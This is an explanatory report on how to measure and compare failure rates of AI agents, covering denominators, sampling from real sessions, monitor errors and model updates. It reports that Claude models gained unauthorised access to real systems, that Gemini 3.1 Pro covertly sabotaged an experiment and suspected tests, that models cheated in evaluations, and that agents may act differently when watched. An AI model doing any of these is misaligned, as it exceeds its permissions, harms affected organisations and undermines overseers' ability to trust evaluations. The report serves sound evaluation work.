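The choice of denominator can change a rate by a factor of thousands. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. After the fourth case emerged, a broader scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million.

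All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, where Claude was told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it. Neither rate measures the risk in that setting. That would require dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs with the misconfiguration.

The rate was far higher in another cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The rates aren't directly comparable because the two assessments used different models and different thresholds for severity. But the 43 runs are more useful than the 481 million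 for estimating the risk from an agent that has open internet access and runs without those safeguards.

### Tests built from real traffic

A developer can also build a test from its own usage records by taking a random sample of past sessions, restoring the files and messages at some point in each one, and letting the new model continue from there. The test then starts with real requests and a representative mix of users and codebases.

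The method works best for short continuations. The recorded user was responding to the old agent, so once the new agent does something different, a simulated user has to take over. The developer also needs realistic stand-ins for live databases, email accounts and other services that the agent could damage. The records cover only settings where people already use the agent, so they can't show how it would behave for a new kind of customer or with a permission no one has yet given it.

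How the developer samples the records determines which users the average mostly represents. Suppose ten users have 1,000 sessions each and 990 users have ten each. About half of a random sample of sessions would come from the ten heavy users. Such a sample is appropriate for predicting the total number of failures. To estimate the typical user's failure rate, the developer should sample users first and then sessions from each user's records.

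A developer may publish only the overall rate from such a test, which describes its whole customer base. A customer also needs the rate for its own kind of work, preferably with the number of users and codebases that rate is based on.

### Privacy, cost and monitoring errors

Rates for small groups can reveal confidential information. If only one hospital uses an agent with a certain records system, publishing the failure rate for that group reveals the hospital's own rate. Requiring at least 50 users per published group would reduce the risk, but would also hide the small groups that an average already obscures. Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems. Customers could instead run a shared test on their own code and return only the counts of runs and failures.

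Cost limits how many groups a developer can study. At $5 per run, 1,000 runs cost $5,000, but a single run of a long task can cost hundreds of dollars. Developers can save a good deal of money by testing broadly with a few runs and then repeating only the suspicious cases. Automated grading saves more, but it introduces its own errors. UK AISI used a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations and tested the model on known examples to estimate how many cases it missed. Because the model may overlook some cheating, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

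A monitor's false alarms can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. It will flag 2.6% of runs in a group with a true failure rate of 2%, and 1% of runs in a group with no failures. If it had a higher false alarm rate in one programming language than in another, the two would appear to differ even if their true failure rates were the same. Evaluators should therefore check a random sample of flagged and unflagged runs from each group.

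### Agents that recognise tests

An agent may behave differently when it suspects a test, and some settings may look more artificial than others. If an agent recognises the test in new projects but not in production systems, the measured gap reflects both the setting and the agent's suspicion. In the AI lab scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs, while the models from companies other than Google each did so in at most two of 20. Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Lynch and colleagues consider this evidence too weak to show whether suspicion made a difference. An agent can also suspect a test without writing it down.

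Starting from real sessions makes tests harder for the agent to recognise. The developer can also compare failure rates in its tests with those in monitored live sessions from the same codebases. If there is a large gap between two groups in the tests but none in live use, the gap may come from the tests. A gap that appears in both is more credible, though live sessions are an imperfect check because detection varies there too.

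### When the model changes

Each update to a model makes the existing group estimates less reliable. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although their dates in the tracker are less than a week apart. Faisal reports scores of 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5. When the average changes this much between models, evaluators can't assume that the worst settings for one model are still the worst for the next.

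Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time, because databases, tools and data formats change even when the model does not. A developer can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks in a fixed set of codebases, so that differences in difficulty between the codebases cancel out.

The panel should include a fresh random sample as well as the codebases with known problems. If the developer retested only the codebases with the worst earlier results, many would seem to improve by chance, and any other codebase that the update had made worse would be missed. The old group estimates can still serve as a prior, but they should count for less after a large update. The developer can judge how much less by checking how well the old rates predict the new ones across the panel.
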